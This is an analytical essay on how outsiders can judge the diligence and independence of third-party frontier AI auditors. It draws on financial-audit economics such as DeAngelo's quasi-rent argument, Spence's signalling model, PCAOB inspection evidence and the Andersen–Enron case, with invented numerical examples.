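# Judging the independence and diligence of third-party AI auditors from observable features

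## What does an outsider need to know about an AI audit, and why is it hard to see?

In a third-party audit, an organisation outside the company that built an AI system examines the system and reports what it found. The audits that attract most attention concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers test these systems before release, but they also profit from the release, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. The organisation that provides it is called the third-party AI auditor, or the evaluator if its work is mainly model testing. The company it examines is the auditee.

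An AI audit is of little use to an outsider who doesn't know how thoroughly the auditor looked or how free it felt to report what it found. Both are hard to observe, partly because of the nature of auditing and partly because of how developers and auditors currently do business.

### What auditors do

Much of the work is model testing, in which the evaluator gives the model questions and tasks and measures the results. A test might check whether the model can write working code for a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards hold against someone trying to defeat them. A model that performs a dangerous task has the capability, but if it fails to perform the task, the evaluator learns only that its own methods did not bring the capability out in the time it had. Brundage and colleagues describe the worst behaviour an evaluator finds as a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do.

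In verification, the auditor checks whether a developer's claim is true. The claim might be about a test score, the computing power used in training, or how well a safeguard works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier developers, describes several ways to do this. An assessor can re-run the developer's tests. It can ask whether a test measures the right thing (a biology quiz might measure knowledge of general microbiology but not the ability to make a weapon). Or it can check the developer's argument that the results show release is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. These checks catch different errors. As the Forum acknowledges, an assessor who reviews only a test's design will miss a bug in the code that ran it. Verification also needs a claim precise enough to check, and Brundage and colleagues complain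 that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for that.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a rule requires. The rule may be a law, a technical standard, or the developer's own published safety policy. For example, the auditor might check whether staff followed the company's release procedure before a launch. Much of the evidence consists of records and interviews. A favourable result is worth no more than the rule behind it, since a company can comply fully with an undemanding policy.

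Writers disagree about which of these activities count as audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing regimes in nine industries, use "audit" broadly enough to include exploratory testing. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous verification and evaluation with deep access to non-public information. They judged that no such auditing fully existed at the end of 2025, though a few recent engagements had reached the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out regulatory compliance but includes another kind of engagement, in which a developer brings in outside specialists because its own team lacks the expertise or staff. These specialists may do excellent work, but they extend the developer's testing more than they check it, and someone who sees their name in a release document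 may not be able to tell which they did.

### Who reads the reports

Companies and government agencies read audit reports to decide whether to buy a model and what to use it for. Few could test a frontier model themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that, because the standard of care for deploying AI is unsettled, relying on a recognised independent assessment gives an adopter evidence to offer if a court later considers whether it was negligent. Investors want to know what risks they are financing. Insurers need to decide whether to cover a developer, or a business that builds on its models, and at what price; some currently exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Regulators can use a report to decide whether to intervene or demand changes. Members of the public mostly decide how far to trust the developer and how much regulation to support.

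These readers can tolerate different amounts of error. An insurer with many clients can charge extra to cover its uncertainty and survive some wrong judgments. A health agency that puts a single model into hospitals cannot spread its risk in this way. A government checking a rival state's compliance with an agreement has to assume that the auditee may be trying to deceive the auditor.

Outsiders also tend to see less than the auditee does. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a company's board and executives would receive the full report, and outsiders would receive a summary or a redacted version. Outsiders currently get less than that. Most results reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, and developers sometimes mention outside testers there without naming them or explaining their methods.

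### Who chooses, who grants access, who pays

An audit involves an auditee, an auditor and a reader. The auditee usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the terms and grants access to the system, and it often pays for the audit. The audit is supposed to benefit the reader, who neither signs the contract nor chooses the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues describe how frontier AI audits worked around the end of 2025. Participation was voluntary. Developers and evaluators worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and outsiders could rarely see their terms on scope, access or the right to publish. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Most could query the model as an ordinary customer can, but could not see its internal workings or the documents on how the developer trained it. Philanthropists covered part of the cost, so not every evaluator depended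 on developers for money. But even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to the next model.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. Its reasoning is that a developer knows its system and can judge where outside testing would be informative. This has some merit, and giving wide access to a valuable model also creates security risks. But a developer can use the same discretion to steer an assessor away from an awkward question, and a reader who cannot see the contract cannot tell whether that happened.

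Stein and colleagues classify auditors by who appoints them, and describe auditors chosen by the auditee as lenient because they hope to be chosen again. This description is an idealised type drawn from the auditing literature. Their case studies did not measure how well each regime worked, so the description gives a reason to suspect leniency but does not show how much to expect.

### Audit quality, diligence and independence

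The most useful definition of a good audit comes from accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Strictly, she meant the market's assessment of that probability, whereas an outsider wants to know the true probability. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name her definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. DeAngelo's definition suits an outsider better because it isolates what the auditor contributes and separates discovering a breach from reporting it, either of which can fail on its own.

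For AI, "a serious fault" can replace the accounting breach: a dangerous capability that the developer has denied, say, or a safeguard that does not work. Audit quality is then

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

The parallel with financial auditing is imperfect. Accountants have had a long time to debate what counts as a material error, but AI evaluators still set different thresholds for when a capability is dangerous. Two competent auditors could therefore see the same behaviour and disagree about whether there was a fault to report.

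Diligence, the effort and competence that an auditor applies to finding faults, governs discovery. It does so within the limits of access. A capable team with three days and a customer's view of the model may have a low chance of discovering anything subtle, through no failing of its own. Independence governs reporting, and here it matters which sense of the word is in play. IESBA (2025), the international board that writes ethical standards for accountants, distinguishes two:

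- Independence of mind, which many writers call independence in fact, is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches and expresses its conclusion free of influences that compromise its judgement. In practice it comes down to an actual willingness to report what the auditor has found.
- Independence in appearance is the absence of facts and circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone had compromised the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

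Outsiders can see only whether an auditor appears independent, and an auditor may appear independent when it isn't, or appear compromised when it isn't. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer may soften a finding because its staff admire the developer's engineers. Another may earn most of its income from one developer and still publish damaging results. A visible tie is a reason to doubt an auditor's willingness to report, but the absence of visible ties is a weaker reason for confidence than it seems, because many influences leave no public trace.

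Independence also matters before the auditor reports anything. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives the example of an important client whose chief executive threatens to dismiss the audit firm if it needs extra time to examine some overseas transactions. The auditor has no finding to suppress yet, but the threat could discourage it from looking, and an auditor who would rather not find a fault can easily avoid finding one by not looking. So diligence and independence are separate questions to ask about an auditor, but a lack of independence can lower both the chance that it finds a fault and the chance that it reports one.

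### Three readings of a clean report

A clean report is one in which the auditor states no serious fault. Brundage and colleagues give a model sentence for a limited engagement: over three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An auditor could write that sentence because the system cannot do this, or because the auditor tested too little, or in the wrong places, to find out. A shorter or vaguer version could also appear after the auditor found something troubling and kept silent, perhaps because it feared losing the client or because the contract gave the developer control over publication. An outsider may not be able to tell from the report which of these happened.

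Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault and auditors never report a fault that is not there. The chance that a system has a serious fault despite a clean report then depends on the auditor as follows.

| Auditor | Chance of discovery | Chance of reporting a discovery | Audit quality | Chance of a serious fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
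| Diligent and independent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.1% |
| Careless but independent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 7.5% |
| Diligent but pliant | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 7.5% |
| Careless and pliant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 9.2% |

A clean report from the best of these auditors should lower a reader's estimate of the risk to about a fifth of what it was, while one from the worst should barely change it. A reader who does not know which auditor wrote the report cannot tell how much to lower that estimate. Even excellent work at finding problems does not help the reader if the auditor will not report them. A careless auditor and a pliant one leave the reader equally exposed, but the careless one needs more time, skill or access, while the pliant one needs protection from the auditee.

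### Why time does not settle the matter

Auditing is a standard example of what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Serious failures are rare, and many faults that an auditor misses come to light years later or never. If, with the same numbers, one missed fault in five becomes public, the diligent and independent auditor would have a 93 per cent chance of a spotless record after twenty audits, and the careless but independent one would have a 75 per cent chance. A spotless record is therefore only slight evidence that an auditor is diligent, and in a small market with few developers, even twenty comparable audits may take a long time to accumulate.

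Financial auditing has a far longer record, and its results are still hard to interpret. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes that auditors' opinions are extraordinarily accurate, and puts the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements (corrections to published accounts) at about 0.025 per cent of annual average market value. Yet the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, had found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". These findings can both be true, because if most companies' accounts are roughly right before the auditor arrives, a poor audit will usually end in a correct opinion. Inspectors may also penalise shortcomings that rarely matter. Aobdia, who studies these inspections, gives their findings more weight because the inspectors are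 experienced former auditors who assess only whether the audit team did its job, so the quality of the client's accounts does not affect their judgment. Measures based on outcomes, such as later corrections, reflect both the auditor's work and the client's.

The same confusion would affect anyone who judged AI auditors by whether the systems they passed later caused harm. A careful developer makes its auditor look good. The developer may also have changed the system since the audit, so a failure six months after a clean report may come from a version the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer retrains the model or alters the software around it.

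Disclosing the evidence would help, but there are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Published test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself do harm. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons but think they explain only part of what developers and evaluators withhold. In financial auditing, an inspector can reopen the auditor's confidential files on the public's behalf. Frontier AI had no equivalent body when Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, so outsiders had to judge an auditor by what they could observe.

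## When does a visible feature tell us anything about an auditor?

An outsider can usually see an auditor's name, its size and some of its clients, and perhaps its credentials and fees. Such a feature is a signal if good auditors have it more often than bad ones. This difference may not last. If readers start to trust auditors with a certain certificate, every auditor has a reason to get it, and it will keep separating good from bad only if bad auditors find it too expensive.

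### What stops a bad auditor from copying a good one

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when education tells employers something about job applicants' ability, which they cannot observe before hiring. In its example, less able applicants are worth 1 to an employer and more able ones are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less able applicants 1 and the more able ones 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises an applicant's pay by 1. If the level is 1.5 units, reaching it costs a less able applicant 1.5 and a more able one 0.75, so only the more able applicants gain by doing so. Any level between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice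 and employers would learn nothing from it.

The signal therefore has to be harder for bad auditors to produce than for good ones. A membership fee or a published statement of principles fails this test, because a careless evaluator can pay the fee or publish the statement as easily as a careful one. A detailed log of what the evaluator tested, for how long and with what results is more likely to pass, because a diligent evaluator already has the records, whereas a lax one would have to do the missing work or invent it.

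Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job but not for others, because the difficulty or expense of acquiring it may be related to only some abilities. The same applies to the two parts of audit quality, finding faults and reporting them. Hiring expert staff may be good evidence that an evaluator can find faults, but an evaluator that intends not to report them can hire experts too.

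A feature can also distinguish good auditors from bad ones if bad conduct would destroy its value, as it would with an established reputation. In Spence's model, job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so signalling costs take its place. AI evaluators can build one because they deal with the same few developers repeatedly. But a valuable reputation deters only an auditor that thinks it might be caught. Suppose an evaluator could save $100,000 by skipping half its tests, with a one-in-twenty chance of being caught. Doing all the tests would be the better deal only if its reputation were worth more than $2 million.

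An auditor cannot alter some of its features. Spence calls these indices and reserves "signal" for features people can alter. An evaluator's founding year is an index. Nobody can fake it, and it may correlate with quality, but the correlation could have a cause that won't persist. If the oldest evaluators today are the most careful because their founders all trained in the same careful laboratory, age will be a poor guide to how careful the old evaluators of the next decade are. Many features of auditors fall between indices and signals. For example, a firm cannot become large at will, but it can grow by merging with another.

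In Spence's model, employers also discover how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs. Readers of audits seldom get such feedback, so they can go on trusting a useless feature for years. The people who appoint auditors may not correct this either. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, to choose between pairs of hypothetical audit teams. The members gave about as much weight to how well the auditor communicated with management and the committee as to its record of accurate opinions. Good communication may well improve an audit, but a lax auditor can probably learn it about as easily as a diligent one.

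### How much a signal is worth after a clean report

Even a genuine signal may not change a reader's conclusion by much. In this invented example, a system has a serious fault with probability 0.3. When the fault is present, a diligent auditor misses it in 40 per cent of cases and a lax one in 90 per cent. Both report whatever they find, and neither raises false alarms.

If 300 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault and diligent auditors examine all 1,000, they miss 120 faults and issue 820 clean reports, so the chance of a fault after a clean report is 120/820, or about 15 per cent. Lax auditors miss 270 faults and issue 970 clean reports, so the chance is about 28 per cent. A reader who thinks the two types of auditor equally likely should average these counts, which gives 195 faults in 895 clean reports, or about 22 per cent.

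Now suppose that 60 per cent of diligent auditors and 30 per cent of lax ones have some visible feature. Two-thirds of the auditors with the feature are then diligent, and the chance of a fault after one of them issues a clean report is

(2/3 × 0.12 + 1/3 × 0.27) / (2/3 × 0.82 + 1/3 × 0.97) = 0.17/0.87 ≈ 19.5%.

| What the reader knows about the auditor | Chance that it is diligent, before it reports | Chance of a serious fault after a clean report |
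|---|---|---|
| It is lax | 0% | 28% |
| It lacks the feature | 36% | 23.5% |
| Nothing | 50% | 22% |
| It has the feature | 67% | 19.5% |
| It is diligent | 100% | 15% |

Although the feature is twice as common among diligent auditors, it lowers the reader's estimate by little more than two percentage points. This is partly because diligent auditors in this example still miss many faults, so even certainty that the auditor was diligent would only lower the estimate to 15 per cent. A feature changes the estimate more when good and bad auditors differ more. If diligent auditors missed just 5 per cent of faults, the same feature would lower the estimate from about 17 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

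A clean report is also slight evidence that the auditor is lax, since lax auditors issue them more often. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the auditor was lax should raise it to 54 per cent after seeing one.

### How researchers measure audit quality

To find out whether good auditors have a feature more often than bad ones, researchers need a way to tell which audits were good. Like other outsiders, they cannot observe this directly, so they use substitute measures, most of them from financial auditing.

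The clearest evidence of a failed audit is a restatement of accounts that the auditor had approved. Apart from clerical corrections, few restatements are false alarms. But restatements are rare, someone has to detect the error first, and both managers and auditors may prefer not to disclose it. A bad audit of accurate accounts produces no restatement. Doxey and colleagues discuss the extreme case of an auditor that does no work and issues a boilerplate clean opinion that happens to be right. They answer that people really worry about the errors such an auditor would make over time, and that researchers can estimate the rate of those errors across a whole market. That rate may be good enough for judging the state of the profession, but it doesn't help a reader compare two auditors with a few clients each.

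Lawsuits and enforcement actions contain more detail because they allege particular failings in particular audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can demand private documents, and it tends to bring only cases it is confident about. However, almost all cases settle, so courts rarely test the allegations. The allegations also depend on who makes them. In the cases that Rajgopal and colleagues collected, plaintiffs' lawyers cited an average of 14.6 violations of auditing standards, while the SEC cited an average of 4.8. The SEC also seems less inclined to pursue the largest audit firms.

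Other researchers look at going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a client may not survive the next year. Clients are more likely to change auditors after receiving this warning, so giving one can suggest independence. But the warning also reduces the auditor's risk of a lawsuit, and an auditor might use it to excuse thin work. A long list of caveats in an AI evaluation could likewise reflect independence or serve to protect the auditor and excuse thin work. Going-concern opinions are also limited to clients in trouble, so they can't be used to judge most audits.

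Abnormal accruals can be calculated for far more companies. Accruals are the difference between reported earnings and cash flow, arising for example from sales the customer hasn't paid for yet. Researchers predict a company's accruals from its change in sales, its plant and equipment and its profitability, using other companies in the same industry and year. They treat the unexplained remainder as a possible sign that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them. This measure can detect manipulation that stays within the accounting rules, which a restatement would not. But the predictions are poor, so the remainder includes a lot of ordinary business variation. A simpler sign of possible manipulation is a profit barely above zero.

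Inspection findings, unlike restatements, are mainly about the auditor's own work. Inspectors from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, typically spend about a week with the auditor's files and staff, then decide whether the work was enough to support the opinion. They choose audits partly by risk and examine only some areas of each. They don't grade the audits that pass, so one that barely passed looks the same as an excellent one. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, cites an audit-industry analysis of 4,668 audits inspected between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors judged 1,451 of them deficient, but only 37 of the 4,668 led to a material restatement. Again, the gap could be due to fussy inspectors or to accounts that were right despite careless auditing.

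Inspection findings also depend on the inspector. Among the four largest US audit firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 per cent in the 2023 inspections to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether auditing improved so quickly. It notes that the SEC had meanwhile cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. It suggests that the regulator may have become laxer, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the inspection process is confidential.

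Audit firms also inspect their own work, but staff have more opportunity to prepare for these inspections. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* that the inspections are often predictable and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits their firm will inspect.

In a back-check, a second party repeats part of the audit, as researchers did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. If the second party picks audits at random and without warning, it can measure the first auditor's accuracy directly, even when the auditee did nothing wrong. Back-checks are expensive, and they require that whatever is being audited stay the same between visits. That is easier to ensure with AI, since a second evaluator can test a stored copy of the same model. But if both evaluators use the same weak method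 of bringing out a capability, they may agree and both be wrong.

### Do the measures agree with each other?

If these measures all captured the same quality, they should identify the same audits. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared fifteen academic measures with confidential results from PCAOB inspections and from audit firms' internal inspections. Only three measures were significantly associated with both sets of results: restatements, profits just above zero, and audit fees. Seven were associated with one set and five with neither.

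An earlier draft, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 audits from 2003 to 2012, of which PCAOB inspectors judged 27 per cent deficient. With other differences between companies held constant, a deficiency was 11 percentage points more likely when there was a restatement and 7 points more likely when the company reported a barely positive profit.

These effects are substantial, but restatements are still a weak signal of a deficient audit. Companies later restated their accounts after 15 per cent of the deficient audits and 10 per cent of the others. On those figures, a restatement should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that inspectors would find the audit deficient from 27 per cent to about 36 per cent, and the absence of one should lower it only to about 26 per cent.

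All the public measures of audit results together explained between 6 and 15 per cent of the variation in inspection findings. Aobdia suggests that this is partly because most of these measures mix the client's accounting with the auditor's work. Inspectors also examine only parts of each audit, which would weaken the match. Auditors had issued going-concern opinions in 9 per cent of the deficient audits and 5 per cent of the rest, the opposite of the pattern many researchers had assumed. Auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer, but failing companies also tend to keep poor records, which make a good audit harder.

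Rajgopal and colleagues used accusations against auditors, rather than inspections, as evidence of poor audits. They read 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 class-action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed, sorted the alleged failings into 45 types, and tested whether 14 common measures predicted the six most frequent, which included insufficient evidence and lack of independence. They compared these cases with companies that had faced similar actions in which nobody accused the auditor. This comparison is sensible because all the companies were in trouble, though some of the unaccused auditors may also have done poor work.

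With all the measures in one model, restatements predicted all six allegations. Audit fees as a share of total fees and the presence of a local industry specialist each predicted five. Accruals predicted all six when tested alone but only one alongside the other measures. Together, the measures had predictive power. For the allegation that the auditor had not understood the client's internal controls, they raised the model's chance of ranking an accused audit above an unaccused one from 63 per cent to about 80 per cent.

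Restatements had some advantage in this test, because a restatement tends to prompt lawyers to look for an auditor to blame. But they also did well when tested against inspections, which makes them the best supported of the measures. Small profits are harder to interpret. Aobdia found more deficiencies among companies with profits just above zero, whereas Rajgopal and colleagues found fewer allegations about companies with small profits. Rajgopal and colleagues suggest that auditors take more care over such clients for fear of lawsuits. The definitions may also differ, because Aobdia excluded companies that made a loss and Rajgopal and colleagues do not mention doing so.

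### Better auditors or better clients?

A feature may correlate with good results because of the clients an auditor has, even if its auditing is no better than anyone else's. Suppose two auditors each catch half of all serious faults, but careful companies favour one of them, so only 5 per cent of its clients have a fault, against 20 per cent of the other's. Faults will slip through in 2.5 per cent of the favoured auditor's engagements and 10 per cent of its rival's. The favoured auditor will look four times as good, and any feature that only it has will seem to indicate better auditing. This selection problem can also work in reverse, since an auditor that takes on difficult clients may have a worse record than its work deserves.

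Rajgopal and colleagues warn that their result for local specialists may partly reflect the specialists' clients. The same doubt applies to large audit firms. Francis, an auditing researcher, said in a lecture that his early studies suggested large firms do better audits, but that later research found this was not universally true. Some researchers try to solve the problem by matching, or comparing only clients that are similar in size, finances and so on. Matching removes the differences that researchers can measure, but the data don't usually cover the honesty of a company's managers.

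The selection problem matters less to some readers, because if careful developers prefer a certain AI auditor, a reader can reasonably be more confident in the systems it passes, however good or bad the auditor is. In the worked example, suppose that only 10 per cent of a lax auditor's clients have a serious fault. After a clean report the chance of a fault is about 9 per cent, which is lower than the 15 per cent for the diligent auditor with ordinary clients. But the risk is low almost entirely because the clients are careful, and the audit reduced it by only one percentage point. If a careless developer then hires the same auditor, perhaps because of its good record, readers who rely on that record will be badly misled.

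Financial researchers can compare thousands of companies, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. When an evaluator has worked with two or three of them, it is hard to tell how much of its record reflects its own work and how much reflects theirs. A researcher would also need nearly 700 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Aobdia found for restatements (15 per cent versus 10). The case for any signal of a good AI auditor will therefore depend for some time on reasoning about incentives and on evidence from other industries. Back-checks could provide direct evidence sooner, because two evaluators that test the same stored model are looking for the same faults in the same developer's work.

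## Do larger audit firms do better audits?

An auditor's size is easy to see, and companies often replace a local accountant with a famous firm when they first sell shares to the public. Establishing that the famous firm does a better audit is harder. DeAngelo argued that a firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by pleasing any one of them, and this is the best-known reason to think larger firms do better audits.

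### What an auditor gains and loses by hiding a fault

According to Simunic and Stein (1986) in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, DeAngelo assumed that an auditor's costs fall as it learns how a client works. Suppose a company's first audit costs the auditor $150,000 and each later audit costs $100,000. If the auditor can charge $110,000 a year for five more years, it will make a profit of $50,000 over those years (ignoring interest), so competing auditors will bid the first fee down to about $100,000. Economists call this low-balling. The winner recovers its first-year loss only if the client keeps it on. The later profit is called a quasi-rent, and the client can threaten to take it away by dismissing the auditor.

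Now give an auditor N clients, each with a quasi-rent of 1. It finds a serious fault at one of them, and that client will dismiss it if it reports the fault. Keeping quiet therefore saves 1. But with probability p someone exposes the auditor, and a fraction f of its other clients then leave. The expected loss is p × f × (N − 1), so honesty pays when

p × f × (N − 1) > 1.

If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent and half of the other clients would leave if it happened, an auditor with 100 clients expects to lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 99 = 4.95 clients by hiding the fault, or about five times what it saves. An auditor with five clients expects to lose only 0.2. In DeAngelo's account, the quasi-rents from the other clients act as a bond that the auditor stands to lose if it cheats, and this bond is larger for larger firms.

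| Number of equal clients | Share of quasi-rents from each | Expected loss from hiding a fault (p = 0.1, f = 0.5) | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.10 | Honesty never pays |
| 5 | 20% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.45 | 22% |
| 25 | 4% | 1.20 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.95 | 2% |

With these values of p and f, an auditor needs at least 22 clients for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where a specialist evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients and can't find more by doing good work. For an evaluator with five clients, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 50%, or if it also had outside income, worth more than another 16 clients, that it would lose after a scandal. Many evaluators may be honest anyway because their staff care about the result,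 but their readers would have to rely on the staff's character, because commercial incentives would give them little assurance.

### Unequal clients, hidden failures and clients who stay

The formula assumes that all clients supply equal quasi-rents. If one client supplies a share s of the auditor's quasi-rents, honesty pays when p × f × (1 − s)/s exceeds 1. So an auditor that gets a fifth of its quasi-rents from one client has the same incentive to protect that client whether it has four other clients or ninety-nine. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) treats the diversification of fee income as the key private incentive for good auditing. The number of clients is a rough proxy for client dependence, the share of an auditor's income or model access that comes from one auditee.

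Fees are also an imperfect guide to quasi-rents. Simunic and Stein point out that the quasi-rent shrinks as the auditor recoups its early discount, and that auditors at the time kept clients for about 20 years on average. So a new client may matter more to an auditor than an old one that pays the same fee. They add that nobody had shown that audit costs fall with experience as the argument requires.

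The bond also depends on the chance that a bad audit will be exposed. If fear of exposure makes auditors behave well, large firms should have the greatest advantage where a failure would probably end in court. Consistent with this, Sun and Liu (2011) found that large auditors were better than small ones at limiting the manipulation of earnings, and that the difference was greater when the client was at high risk of a lawsuit. AI evaluators have less reason to expect exposure, since many of the faults they miss or conceal may never come to light.

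DeAngelo assumed that an auditor caught cheating would lose all its other clients, an assumption Simunic and Stein call extreme. Companies hire a reputable auditor because investors trust its opinion. Once investors stop trusting the auditor, an honest company has good reason to leave, but a company with something to hide has less.

Clients might also leave an auditor for being too strict. If a fraction g of the other clients would leave after seeing it report a fault, honesty is profitable only when (p × f − g) × (N − 1) exceeds 1. With p × f at 0.05, honesty is unprofitable for an auditor with any number of clients if g is 0.05 or more. A large auditor would then have more to lose from honesty than a small one. This could easily happen in AI, where every developer will read what an evaluator publishes about a competitor's model.

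Simunic and Stein's most basic objection is that an auditor who conceals a known error commits fraud. The people responsible risk prison and the loss of their licence, whatever the size of their firm, and this probably outweighs any worry about fees. On that view, large and small firms differ in their ability to find errors and their judgement of ambiguous cases, but hardly at all in their willingness to report clear errors. The objection has less force for AI evaluators. They generally have no licence to lose, and there is no settled definition of a serious fault, so an evaluator that wants to please its client can often call its silence a matter of judgement.

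Larger firms might also do better audits because they have more reason to invest in things like methods and training. *Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets* analyses such investments, which serve all of an auditor's clients and so are more worthwhile when more clients share the cost. They would raise the chance of discovering a fault, whereas DeAngelo's bond affects that chance only indirectly.

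### The evidence on the largest accounting firms

Most studies compare the largest international accounting firms with all others. Mergers and one collapse have reduced the largest firms from eight to four, so researchers often call them the "Big N".

Simunic and Stein reviewed the early studies and found them suggestive but inconclusive. In one, the share prices of 51 companies that switched between large and small auditors moved in the expected direction, but the effect was not statistically significant. Large audit firms charged more than small ones in an Australian sample but not in an American one.

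Later research mostly favoured the large firms. Their clients tended to have smaller abnormal accruals, a possible sign of less manipulation. The large firms were also better at judging which clients would fail, with fewer false warnings and fewer missed bankruptcies. But Ryu and Roh examined 1,332 companies and found that large firms were less likely to issue going-concern warnings to clients in financial trouble, and that they set higher thresholds for what counts as a material problem. Fewer warnings could mean leniency or fewer false alarms, so this result doesn't clearly favour either side.

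The large firms' advantage could still be due to their clients. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) investigated this with propensity-score matching. They used each company's size, finances and other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to hire a large firm, then paired large firms' clients with smaller firms' clients that had nearly the same estimated likelihood. The two groups did not differ significantly in abnormal accruals, the return that investors demanded for holding the clients' shares, or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

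Matching requires many choices, such as how similar a pair must be and whether one company can appear in several pairs. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that the result depended on these choices or on the measures of quality. They tried random combinations of choices that made the two groups comparable, and under most of them the large firms still did better on most measures.

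The reply makes it hard to argue that larger firms' advantage comes entirely from their clients, but the advantage is probably modest, because it appears under some reasonable methods and not others. Lawrence and colleagues' result did not rule out a modest advantage, since a statistically insignificant difference is not necessarily zero. Matching also provides little evidence about the very largest companies, because so few of them hire a small auditor.

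This evidence is a poor test of DeAngelo's argument as it applies to AI. In the numerical example, an auditor with 100 equal clients is already well above the number at which honesty becomes profitable, so having 2,000 clients need not make it more honest. Many smaller accounting firms may also be above that threshold, which might help explain why national firms below the top group did no better than local ones at predicting which clients would fail. An AI evaluator with five possible clients is below the threshold, and comparisons among accounting firms seldom include a firm with so few.

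### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was the smallest of the five largest accounting firms in 2001, but its 2,300 audit clients (PBS, 2002) were far more than DeAngelo's argument requires. If each client had been worth the same to the firm, then with the earlier values of p and f, hiding a fault would have cost the firm about 115 times what it saved.

One of them was Enron, an energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen had audited it for 16 years by then. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the 2000 audit, against an average of $9 million among the leading companies in the Dow Jones index, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002). Enron's annual proxy statement to shareholders listed a further $27 million for other services. Andersen's partners had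 discussed whether fees this large would look like a threat to their independence.

Still, $52 million was a small part of the firm's income. Accountancy Age's *Andersen on the up* (2001) gives Andersen's worldwide revenue for the year to August 2001 as £6.4 billion, or a little over $9 billion, so Enron supplied about 0.6 per cent. CFO magazine reported a much higher figure, $100 million a year from consulting alone, when Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that the money had made his firm less vigilant. Even that would have been only about 1 per cent of revenue. DeAngelo's arithmetic lends some support to Berardino's view, because if quasi-rents were proportional to revenue, the expected loss from hiding a fault for a client with a 0.6 per cent share would be about eight times the gain.

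But the work took place mainly in Houston, where Enron was far more important. It was the largest client in Andersen's Gulf Coast region. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen’s Reputation in Shreds* describes how Andersen's staff had their own floor in Enron's headquarters and carried Enron identity cards. If, for illustration, the Houston office brought in 2 per cent of the firm's revenue, Enron would have supplied about 30 per cent of the office's. With the same p and f, hiding a fault would then have cost the office only about an eighth of what it saved, even though the firm as a whole would have lost far more than it saved. The lead partner, David Duncan, may have depended on Enron even more than the office did.

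Some evidence suggests that the trouble went beyond a single client. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* compares Andersen's Houston clients with those of other large auditors in the city, and finds that Andersen's were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings. Nationally, Andersen's clients did not differ significantly from those of other large auditors in their abnormal accruals or going-concern opinions. We would expect this if the problem was local, though Andersen's Houston clients may also have differed from its competitors' clients in ways the comparison missed.

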